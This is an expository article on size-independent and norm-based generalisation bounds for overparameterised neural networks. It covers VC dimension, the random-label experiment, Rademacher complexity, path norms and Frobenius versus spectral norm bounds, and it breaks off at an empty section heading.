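# Data-dependent, size-independent generalisation bounds for overparameterised neural networks, and where they remain loose

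## Why do parameter counts fail to explain generalisation?

A generalisation bound is a guarantee on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The classical bounds, which go back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, get weaker as the model gains parameters (adjustable numbers). They are informative for a small model and a large sample. Neural networks commonly predict well with many more parameters than training examples, but the classical formulas give upper limits on their error rate far above 100 per cent. Theorists have therefore tried to build bounds from other quantities: the size of the weights, the confidence of the predictions, the distance that training moves the network from its starting point, and the training data themselves. Some of the resulting formulas do not include the network's width.

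### Errors and gaps

In classification, the standard setting, a learner receives a sample $S$ of $n$ training examples, each with an input $x_i$ (a list of $d$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel) and a label $y_i$. For example, the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 and hold out 10,000 for testing. A neural network is a function $f$ from inputs to labels with adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes until the outputs match the training labels.

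The training error $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)$ is the fraction of training examples that $f$ gets wrong. The true error $\mathrm{err}(f)$ is the probability that $f$ gets a fresh example from the same distribution wrong. Practitioners don't know the distribution, so they estimate the true error by the test error, the fraction of held-out examples that $f$ gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. This framework assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call that a substantial assumption, but not one at stake in the puzzle about neural networks.

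A network is overparameterised if it has more weights than there are training examples, which is usually enough to fit any labels. A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is 1 or more, since no error rate exceeds 1.

Measuring the error of one finished network needs no theory of networks. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages, covers any function chosen before anyone looks at the examples used to judge it:

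$$\Pr\big[\,|\mathrm{err}(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)|>\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 test images, the true error is within 1.4 percentage points of the test error, at 95 per cent confidence, for a network of any size. Bounds computed from the training data are meant instead to explain why a network that fits its training examples should also do well on new ones, and which of its properties are responsible.

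### Counting functions

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the training error, because training uses the same examples to choose $f$. Given enough candidate functions, one of them will match the labels by luck. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which fixes a hypothesis class $F$, the set of functions that training might return, and shows that training error is close to true error for every function in $F$ at once, including whichever one training picks.

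For a finite class of $N$ functions the argument takes two lines. Each function has probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ of a misleading training error, so the probability that at least one of them misleads is at most $N$ times that (the "union bound"). Setting the total equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $f$ in $F$ together,

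$$|\mathrm{err}(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on the number of functions $N$ only through its logarithm, so with a million candidates and 13,007 examples the gap is at most 2.6 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. But if each of a network's $p$ weights is a 32-bit number, there are up to $2^{32p}$ settings, so $\ln N$ is about $22p$. The bound then exceeds 1, and is vacuous, once the network has more than about one weight for every eleven examples. For a network with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, it is about 19.

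That calculation charges for every setting of the weights, including the vast numbers that behave identically. A finer count looks only at behaviour on the data. For functions with two possible outputs, the growth function $\Pi_F(n)$ is the largest number of different labellings that $F$ can produce on any $n$ inputs. It is finite even when $F$ is infinite, and it can take the place of $N$. Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (2012), in the chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* of their textbook, derive the following bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $f$ in $F$:

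$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\Pi_F(n)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce all $2^n$ labellings of them, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $D$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, since an interval can pick out any subset of two points but cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Straight lines dividing a plane have VC dimension 3. As long as $n$ is no larger than $D$, the growth function equals $2^n$ and the middle term of the bound is $\sqrt{2\ln 2}$, about 1.18, so the bound is vacuous whatever the training error. Once $n$ exceeds $D$, the growth function rises only polynomially in $n$ and the bound starts to shrink. Uniform convergence over all possible distributions holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite, but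 the sample has to be several times larger than $D$ before the guarantee is useful.

For neural networks, $D$ is huge. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,z)$ for input $z$, have VC dimension at most of order $pL\ln p$, where $p$ is the number of weights and $L$ the number of layers. They also built networks that reach order $pL\ln(p/L)$. Because these classes can shatter that many points, a better proof could not lower the upper bound enough for parameter counts to explain generalisation.

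Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, trained networks on which the arithmetic is easy to follow. Their task is to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with $n=13{,}007$ training images scaled to 32 by 32 pixels, so $d=1{,}024$. Their networks have a single hidden layer of $m$ units (two layers of weights), with $m$ running from $2^6$ to $2^{18}$. At the widest setting the hidden layer has $1{,}024\times 262{,}144$ weights, about 270 million. The parameter-counting bound for such a network is of order $\sqrt{dm/n}$ if one ignores constants and logarithms, and that is

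$$\sqrt{\frac{268{,}435{,}456}{13{,}007}}\approx 144.$$

Reducing this bound to 1 would take some 270 million labelled digits. Even for the narrowest network in the experiment, with 64 hidden units, the bound is about 2.2, and by this calculation a useful guarantee would need a width of 12 or less.

Besides having a bad constant, the formula moves in the wrong direction as networks get wider. Each quadrupling of the width doubles $\sqrt{dm/n}$, while the test error of real networks tends to fall. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of photographed house numbers, without regularisation (any device in training to keep the network simple). A width of 128 was enough for zero training error on both, but much wider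 networks did better on test images.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested a possible defence of parameter counting, that a network may be able to represent all those functions without ever reaching them in training. They trained each of several standard image classifiers twice, once on the real data and once on a copy in which every label was replaced by a random draw from the available classes. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps computed from small batches of examples. In the randomly labelled copy, a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane", so nothing learned from the labels could help classify a new image.

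Training took only a small constant factor longer, although they had expected it to stall or slow down badly. The CIFAR-10 results below come from runs without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In these runs, all four networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
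|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels without any retuning, and its test accuracy was 0.11 per cent, about chance level. With two common regularisers, dropout and weight decay, it still fitted 91.18 per cent. The one exception was the small AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random noise, and the networks fitted those too, faster than real images with random labels.

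They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only $2n+d$ weights can take any chosen values on any $n$ distinct inputs. The construction picks a direction in input space along which all the inputs land at different points ($d$ weights), places one hidden unit's threshold just below each point ($n$ weights), and solves for the output weights ($n$ more). A solution always exists because each unit responds only to points above its threshold, so the equations form a triangular system, solvable one row at a time. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at the resolution they used, the network needs 102,352 weights, about a twelfth as many as the smallest network in the table.

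Suppose a guarantee has the form $\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)+B$, where $B$ is the same for every function the network can represent and does not depend on the labels. The guarantee must also hold for images whose labels are drawn uniformly at random from ten classes. Every function then has a true error of exactly 0.9, but the trained Inception network had a training error of 0. So $B$ must be at least 0.9, barring the unlucky samples that $\delta$ allows for. $B$ takes the same value on the real labels, where the gap for the same architecture was only about 0.14. Refining the count doesn't help, because the guarantee still has to cover the network that memorised random labels. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, call any analysis based solely on the number of possible labellings "doomed" for this reason.

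Considering only the functions that training can reach doesn't solve the problem either, because the same training procedure also reached the networks that memorised random labels. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 republication, Zhang and colleagues informally call the set of models that training can reach the network's "effective capacity". They conclude from the experiment that a measure cannot be a good measure of generalisation if it is the same for real and randomised labels. This does not rule out measures evaluated on the trained network, such as the size of its weights, because these can differ between the network that learned from real labels and the one that memorised random ones.

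### Rademacher complexity and the standard theorem

Most of the bounds that try to use this room start from a single theorem. It replaces the VC dimension with a quantity that theorists evaluate on the training inputs at hand. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class $F$ of real-valued functions is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right],$$

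where $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ are independent fair coin flips with values $+1$ and $-1$, and $\mathbb{E}_\sigma$ is the average over them. In words: flip a coin for each training input, find the function in $F$ whose outputs agree best with the flips, write down the average agreement, and average that over all possible flips. For functions with outputs $\pm1$, a class with one member scores 0, since a single function agrees with random signs only half the time. A class that can produce every pattern of signs scores 1. The definition is close to a mathematical form of the random-label experiment, and Zhang and colleagues concluded from their results that the complexity of the full class of functions their networks can represent is about 1.

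The theorem also uses the margin, which is the score a network gives to the correct class minus the highest score it gives to any other. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one a more decisive answer. For a chosen threshold $\gamma>0$, the margin loss $\ell_\gamma$ of an example is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least $\gamma$, and falls in a straight line in between. Write $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)$ for its average over the training examples and $\ell_\gamma\circ F$ for the class of functions that map an example to its loss under some $f$ in $F$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

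$$\mathrm{err}(f)\;\le\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\ell_\gamma\circ F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The constants 2 and 3 come from the proof. Let $\Phi(S)$ be the largest gap between true and training loss over the whole class. Swapping one training example for another changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/n$, so by McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, $\Phi$ is close to its average with high probability. To bound the average, we use a second sample of $n$ fresh examples to stand in for the true distribution. Both samples come from the same distribution, so flipping a coin to decide whether to exchange their $i$-th examples doesn't change the average. The coin flips are the $\sigma_i$, and each sample contributes one Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor 2. This complexity is averaged over all possible samples, and a second use of McDiarmid's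 inequality replaces it with the complexity on the actual sample. Because the complexity is multiplied by 2, the replacement adds two square-root terms to the one from the first use, for a total of 3.

The margin loss $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)$ penalises mistakes and correct predictions with margin below $\gamma$ on the training data. The square-root term allows for an unrepresentative sample. It does not depend on the network, and for $n=13{,}007$ and $\delta=0.05$ it is about 0.036. Both terms are small for a well-trained network on a reasonably large sample, so whether the bound is useful depends on the complexity term.

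That term depends on the data, and the gain can be large. Suppose a source produces only 100 different inputs, so that a sample of 10,000 contains each about 100 times. An enormous network can fit any labels on 100 distinct inputs, and its VC dimension may be in the billions. But it must give the same answer to every copy of an input, and the coin flips for those copies mostly cancel, so its Rademacher complexity on this sample is only about 0.08. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) proved a general version of this in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, showing that the complexity is at most of order $\sqrt{D_S/n}$, where $D_S$ is the VC dimension of the class on the actual sample rather than on worst-case inputs. Image data do not repeat like this, but they are still far from the worst case.

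The complexity depends on the inputs, but for two-class functions under the plain error count it does not depend on the labels, because a fair random sign multiplied by a fixed label of $\pm1$ is still a fair random sign. So if $F$ contains every function the network can represent, this theorem fails to explain the random-label experiment, just as VC bounds do. On distinct images, a big enough network can produce any pattern of 0 and 1 losses, so it can have a loss of 1 wherever the random sign is $+1$ and a loss of 0 wherever it is $-1$. The complexity of the loss class is then one half, and the bound includes twice this complexity, so it is at least 1 and therefore vacuous.

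To improve on this, theorists make $F$ smaller, for instance by admitting only networks whose weights are small in some norm, and prove that the smaller class has low complexity. They can seldom compute the complexity exactly, because each pattern of coin flips requires solving a separate training problem, and for some classes these problems are computationally intractable. They instead bound the complexity with a formula, which may or may not depend on the width $m$. Any such proof still relies on uniform convergence, and researchers dispute whether uniform convergence can ever give tight bounds for trained networks.

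### Three properties of a bound

"Independent of size", "non-vacuous" and "explains generalisation" are separate properties of a bound, though people who discuss these results often treat them as if they occurred together. Published bounds have almost every combination of the three.

A bound with no explicit width term can still exceed 1, because its other factors can be large. It can also grow with width in practice if it contains the norm of a weight matrix and wider networks end training with larger norms. Neyshabur and colleagues found that the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries) increased with width in their trained networks.

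Lei and Xie's bound contains a logarithm of the width $m$, yet they report values below 1 for heavily overparameterised networks, where a bound based on the parameter count gave 144. However, a non-vacuous bound, meaning one below 1, may not help in choosing between networks, since it could be 0.5 for all of them.

A bound can rank networks correctly even if it depends on their size and is vacuous. Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound with an explicit $\sqrt{m/n}$ term, where $m$ is the network's width and $n$ is the number of training examples. The bound is vacuous because the capacity it assigns to a network is far larger than $n$. Yet of all the bounds they compared on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it was the only one that decreased as the networks got wider, as the test error did.

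A bound should also capture how test error changes with the number of training examples, not just with width. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) varied the number of training examples, $n$, for a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units. The Neyshabur bound's main term, which is meant to be independent of width, shrank at best like $n^{-0.066}$, while the test error shrank like $n^{-0.35}$. At these rates, ten times the data reduces the main term by about 14 per cent and the test error by about 55 per cent.

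## How can the size of the weights replace their number?

Capping the size of the weights shrinks the hypothesis class without limiting their number. The reasoning is easiest to follow for linear predictors, and most proofs for deeper networks reduce the problem to that case.

### Linear predictors

A linear predictor has one weight per input coordinate and outputs the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. Let $F$ contain every linear predictor whose weight vector has length $\|w\|$ (the square root of the sum of squares) at most $M$, and suppose that no training input is longer than $B$. Then

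$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)&=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\|w\|\le M} w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\Big]\\
&=\frac Mn\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\Big\|\\
&\le\frac Mn\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\Big\|^2}\\
&=\frac Mn\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}\;\le\;\frac{MB}{\sqrt n}.
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the definition, with the sum moved inside the dot product. The next line holds because the best $w$ points in the same direction as $\sum\sigma_i x_i$, which makes the dot product $M$ times that vector's length. The inequality after it is Jensen's, since an average never exceeds the square root of the average square. The last line comes from expanding the square into terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\,x_i\cdot x_j$. When $i\ne j$, the product of two independent coin flips averages to zero, so only the $n$ squared lengths remain.

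The sum $\sum\sigma_i x_i$ is a random walk in which each coin flip $\sigma_i$ determines whether the step along $x_i$ is forwards or backwards. After $n$ steps, the walk is typically about $B\sqrt n$ from its start, not $Bn$. The proof uses only lengths and dot products, so the result doesn't depend on the input dimension $d$. With $M=10$, $B=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the complexity is at most 0.1 for any $d$.

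Linear predictors with a million weights can shatter 10,000 points, which makes the VC bound vacuous. A bound based on the size of the weights can still be informative, because a small weight vector can match arbitrary labels only with small outputs. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. The shortest weight vector that gives output $\gamma y_i$ on every example, for labels $y_i=\pm1$, is $\gamma\sum y_i x_i$, which has length $\gamma\sqrt n$. If the weight vector's length is at most $M=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, then $\gamma$ can be at most 0.1.

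The margin threshold in the standard theorem takes this into account. With two classes, the sign of the output is the prediction, and the margin is the output times the label. The margin loss has slope at most $1/\gamma$, and a loss with slope at most $\rho$ multiplies the complexity by at most $\rho$, a rule in the lecture notes for Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024). So the complexity term is at most $2MB/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. In the example, this is 0.2 at $\gamma=1$. At $\gamma=0.1$ it is 2, and the bound is vacuous, as it must be because the class can match any labels at that margin.

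### Two layers and the path norm

A two-layer ReLU network with $m$ hidden units computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(0,\,u_j\cdot x),$$

where $u_j$ is the vector of weights into hidden unit $j$ and $a_j$ is the weight out of it. The obvious way to copy the linear argument is to cap the length of the vector $a$ at $M_a$ and the length of each $u_j$ at $M_u$. In a Stanford lecture on this approach, Ma, Lin and Wang (2021), in *Machine Learning Theory*, obtain a complexity of at most $2M_aM_uB\sqrt{m/n}$, which grows with the width.

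A better proof would not remove the $\sqrt m$, because the class grows with $m$. If all $m$ units have the same incoming weights $u$ and each outgoing weight is $M_a/\sqrt m$, the caps still hold, but the network computes $\sqrt m\,M_a\max(0,u\cdot x)$. This is $\sqrt m$ times what a single unit can produce, so a width-free bound needs a different measure of the weights' size.

The ReLU suggests one. It is positively homogeneous, meaning that $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for any $c>0$. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight therefore leaves the function unchanged. The path norm $\sum_j|a_j|\,\|u_j\|$ also stays the same under this rescaling. Suppose it is at most $P$, and write $\bar u_j=u_j/\|u_j\|$ for the direction of $u_j$. Then for any pattern of coin flips

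$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\|u_j\|\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\max(0,\bar u_j\cdot x_i)\Big]\le\frac Pn\,\sup_{\|\bar u\|=1}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\max(0,\bar u\cdot x_i)\Big|.$$

The equality uses homogeneity to pull the length $\|u_j\|$ out of each unit. The inequality holds because a weighted sum is at most the total weight times the largest item. This step removes the width because it replaces the sum over $m$ units with the one unit that agrees best with the coin flips, which is the same however many units the network has.

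Two steps remain. Removing the absolute value costs at most a factor of 2, since the flips $\sigma$ and $-\sigma$ are equally likely. Removing the ReLU costs nothing, because by Talagrand's contraction lemma a function with slope at most 1 cannot raise the complexity. What is left is a linear predictor with $M=1$, whose complexity is at most $B/\sqrt n$, so

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)\le\frac{2PB}{\sqrt n}.$$

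Ma and colleagues describe $P$ as a fixed budget that the network can distribute among any number of units. Splitting one unit into a thousand copies, each with a thousandth of the outgoing weight, changes neither the function nor the path norm. Adding a unit whose weights are all zero also changes neither, so a wider network can compute every function that a narrower one can with the same path norm. The largest margin attainable on the training data with path norm 1 therefore never falls as the width increases, and the bound for the network that attains it never gets worse. The margin stops improving after $n+1$ hidden units, because any larger network can be simplified to $n+1$ units without changing its outputs on the $n$ examples. This argument applies to the network with the largest margin for its path norm, and training may return a different one.

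Ordinary weight decay does, however, favour a small path norm. For a single hidden unit, $\tfrac12(a_j^2+\|u_j\|^2)$ is at least $|a_j|\,\|u_j\|$, with equality when $|a_j|=\|u_j\|$. Rescaling can always make $|a_j|$ and $\|u_j\|$ equal without changing the function. For example, a unit with incoming length 4 and outgoing weight 1 has a half-sum of squares of 8.5, and rescaling both to 2 lowers this to 4, which is the unit's path norm. So among two-layer ReLU networks that fit the data equally well, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights also has the smallest path norm.

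All of this depends on homogeneity. Lei and Xie point out that the standard argument holds only for the ReLU, and that it is hard to get meaningful path-norm bounds for general activation functions. Their theorem avoids the problem by measuring the path norm of the change in the weights from their initial values.

### From Bartlett to layer-by-layer peeling

The idea that the size of the weights could matter more than their number is some two decades older than the random-label experiment. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, studied two-layer networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most $A$, then the probability of error is at most an estimate from the training data plus a term of order

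$$A^3\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}},$$

ignoring logarithms of $A$ and $n$. The number of hidden units does not appear. Bartlett suggested that this might explain why networks with far more weights than examples generalise, and took it as support for weight decay and for early stopping (ending training before the weights grow large).

The proof uses a scale-sensitive version of the VC dimension, the fat-shattering dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs at scale $\gamma$ only if it can produce outputs at least $\gamma$ above or below some reference values in every possible pattern. Two-layer networks with capped weights and unlimited hidden units have infinite VC dimension, but their fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. The linear predictor that could match any labels, but only with outputs of 0.1, shows the same effect.

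Bartlett's bounds were weak for deep networks. His earlier conference paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...*, gave a bound for $L$ layers that grows like $(cA)^{L(L+1)/2}$ for some constant $c$. The exponent is 3 for two layers, 15 for five and 55 for ten.

In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) asked which norms of the weights allow a bound that does not depend on width. They studied ReLU networks using a family of norms that take the $\ell_p$ norm of each unit's incoming weights, then the $\ell_q$ norm of the results across a layer. Setting $p=q=2$ gives the Frobenius norm, which weight decay controls. Setting $q=\infty$ gives the largest unit norm in the layer, so bounding it caps each unit separately.

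"Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks" proves a bound in terms of the $\ell_{p,q}$ norms of the weights, and the width drops out of it whenever $1/p+1/q\ge1$. The Frobenius norm, with $p=q=2$, lies exactly on this boundary. When $1/p+1/q<1$, the bound for a network of width $m$ and depth $L$ contains the factor $m^{(1-1/p-1/q)(L-1)}$, and the paper shows that some such dependence on width is unavoidable for three or more layers.

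A cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights still lets the output grow with width, because units can be copied. Suppose each unit's incoming weights have Euclidean length at most 1 ($p=2$, $q=\infty$), and a unit in the next layer adds up $m$ copies of a hidden unit with weights $1/\sqrt m$. Its incoming weights have length 1, but its output is $\sqrt m$ times that of the original hidden unit, so 10,000 copies multiply the output by 100 without breaking any cap. A Frobenius cap prevents this, because $m$ copies of the same weights have $\sqrt m$ times the Frobenius norm.

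For the Frobenius norm, their bound is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)\le 2^{L-1}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L M_j\Big)\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\text{linear}),$$

where $M_j$ caps the Frobenius norm of layer $j$ and the last factor is the complexity of linear predictors of length 1. With one layer the power of 2 disappears and, as *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) notes, so does any dependence on the input dimension.

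The proof removes one layer at a time. It replaces the top weight matrix by its cap $M_L$, removes the ReLU below it, and repeats until only the input is left. Each use of the contraction lemma to remove a ReLU multiplies the bound by 2 when the quantity inside is a length or an absolute value, as it was in the two-layer proof. With ten layers these factors multiply to 512, and since the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, offsetting them takes 262,144 times as much data.

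They left open whether a better proof could remove this factor, but showed that the same style of induction could not do so for the ReLU. In an example with three data points, they took a class of non-negative functions, formed every combination of its members with total absolute weight at most 1, and applied a ReLU. This raised the complexity by a twelfth, although the weights had not grown. They also showed that if only the sum of squares over the whole network is capped, as in weight decay, any bound must depend exponentially on depth. For instance, if the layers' squared Frobenius norms average 4, the product of the norms can be as large as $2^L$.

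### Moving the factor inside a logarithm

A simple example shows that depth should sometimes not matter at all. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, considered an "ultra-thin" network with a single unit in every layer:

$$x\mapsto\max(0,\,w_L\cdot\max(0,\dots w_2\cdot\max(0,\,w_1\cdot x))),\qquad \|w_1\|\prod_{j=2}^L|w_j|\le M.$$

Here $w_1$ is a vector and the other weights are single numbers. If those numbers are positive, we can factor them out by homogeneity, and the network computes $\max(0,w\cdot x)$ for some $w$ of length at most $M$. If one of them is negative, the output is zero, which is the same as taking $w=0$. So the class is the same at every depth, and its complexity is always at most $MB/\sqrt n$. The peeling bound for 21 layers is about a million times larger.

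Golowich and colleagues kept the peeling argument but applied it to a different quantity. Write $\Pi$ for the product of the caps $M_1\cdots M_L$, and let $\lambda>0$ be a number to choose later. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a quantity is at most $1/\lambda$ times the logarithm of the average of its exponential (after multiplying the quantity by $\lambda$). They peeled the layers inside that exponential, where each ReLU still costs a factor of 2, and arrived at

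$$n\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)\le\frac1\lambda\ln\Big(2^L\;\mathbb E_\sigma\exp\big(\lambda\,\Pi\,\big\|\textstyle\sum_i\sigma_i x_i\big\|\big)\Big).$$

The logarithm turns the factor $2^L$ into an added term, $L\ln2/\lambda$. The rest is the random walk from the linear case. Its average length contributes at most $\Pi B\sqrt n$, and its fluctuations, which are small because flipping one coin moves the endpoint by at most $2B$, contribute at most $\lambda\Pi^2B^2n/2$. Choosing $\lambda$ to balance the depth term against the fluctuations gives their Theorem 1:

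$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)\le\frac{B\,\big(\sqrt{2\ln(2)\,L}+1\big)\prod_{j=1}^L M_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The theorem covers networks with a single real output and activation functions, such as the ReLU, that act on each unit separately, have slope at most 1 and are positively homogeneous. The width does not appear in the bound, and the depth appears only under a square root.

| Layers $L$ | Factor from plain peeling, $2^{L-1}$ | Factor in Theorem 1, $\sqrt{2\ln(2)L}+1$ |
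|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 6.3 |
| 50 | about $5.6\times10^{14}$ | 9.3 |

The same method works when the cap applies to the sum of absolute weights into each unit, as in Bartlett's analysis. The complexity is then at most $2B\sqrt{L+1+\ln d}\,\prod_j M_j/\sqrt n$, and the activation function need not be homogeneous. For five layers with cap $A$, the bound grows as $A^5$ instead of $A^{15}$. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) uses this result to show how closely networks with limited norms can approximate other functions.

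In practice, people don't fix the caps before training. Golowich and colleagues point out that this is easy to handle by applying the theorem to a series of classes whose caps double each time and taking a union bound over them. The guarantee then holds for whatever network training returns, with that network's own norms in the formula.

### Removing depth altogether

The formula in Theorem 1 still grows with $L$, although the complexity of the ultra-thin network does not. Golowich and colleagues removed this dependence on depth by comparing two norms of each weight matrix. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and it is never larger than the Frobenius norm. The two norms are equal only when the matrix has rank one, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single line.

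If the layers' Frobenius norms multiply to at most $\Pi$ and their spectral norms multiply to at least $\Gamma$, then the ratios of Frobenius to spectral norm multiply to at most $\Pi/\Gamma$. Each ratio is at least 1, so at least one of the first $r$ layers has a ratio of at most $(\Pi/\Gamma)^{1/r}$. If $\Pi/\Gamma=100$ and $r=50$, that bound is about 1.10, so this layer is close to rank one.

Replacing the layer by its best rank-one approximation changes the network's outputs only slightly. A rank-one layer passes on a single number, so the layers above it compute a function of one variable with limited slope. Composing a class with such functions adds little complexity, however many layers compute them. The complexity therefore comes mainly from the part of the network below the rank-one layer, which has at most $r$ layers.

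The choice of $r$ involves a trade-off. The complexity of an $r$-layer network grows like $\sqrt{r/n}$, while the error from the replacement shrinks like $1/\sqrt r$. The two are equal at $r=\sqrt n$, where both are $n^{-1/4}$. For a loss with slope at most $1/\gamma$, the resulting bound is of order

$$\frac{B\,\Pi}{\gamma}\cdot\min\left\{\frac{(\ln n)^{3/4}\sqrt{\ln(\Pi/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}},\;\sqrt{\frac Ln}\right\},$$

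with the logarithms read as 1 if they are smaller. The left-hand option contains neither width nor depth.

The left-hand option needs more data to shrink, because halving a quantity that scales as $n^{-1/4}$ takes 16 times as many examples, against four times for $n^{-1/2}$. For networks of ordinary depth, the right-hand option is also smaller. With 50,000 examples and $\ln(\Pi/\Gamma)$ at its minimum of 1, the left-hand option is smaller only beyond about 8,000 layers, ignoring the constants that the formula omits. Its value is mainly theoretical, as a proof that a norm condition can be enough to make the required sample size independent of the network's size.

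The norm condition is also demanding, because both $\Pi$ and $\Pi/\Gamma$ have to stay below a constant as networks get deeper. Golowich and colleagues call this "quite restrictive in practice". If every layer has Frobenius norm 2, then $\Pi=2^L$, and the bound again grows exponentially with depth, now through the norms.

### Why the spectral norm is not enough

Since the spectral norm is the smaller of the two, a bound that used it alone would be more attractive. Golowich and colleagues proved that no such bound can be free of width. If each layer has spectral norm at most $M_j$, then for some inputs and some loss with slope $1/\gamma$ the complexity is at least of order

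$$\frac{B\prod_j M_j}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac mn}.$$

In their construction, the inputs fall into $m$ groups, each along its own coordinate axis, and the first layer is a diagonal matrix. A spectral cap of 1 allows all $m$ diagonal entries to equal 1 at once, so for any pattern of coin flips the network can respond to only the groups whose flips have a positive sum. Each group of $n/m$ inputs contributes an agreement of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, so the $m$ groups together contribute $\sqrt{mn}$, and dividing by $n$ gives $\sqrt{m/n}$. Under a Frobenius cap, the squares of the entries must sum to at most 1, so each entry is about $1/\sqrt m$ and the width cancels.

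An earlier lower bound, by Bartlett and colleagues, grew only with the product of the spectral norms, not with the width. Both results indicate that bounds which cap each layer separately cannot in general avoid a product of norms. However, the newer lower bound is a worst-case result. It depends on specially chosen inputs and, for more than one layer, on an activation function that picks out the largest coordinate instead of acting on each unit separately, so better bounds may still be possible on particular data.

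Spectral norms alone can give a generalisation bound. Their product limits how fast the network's output can change, and the class of all functions with limited slope has a complexity that shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ samples and $d$ input coordinates, whatever the network's depth. With 1,024 input coordinates, halving this bound would take $2^{1024}$ times as much data.

### Sellke's refinement and later work

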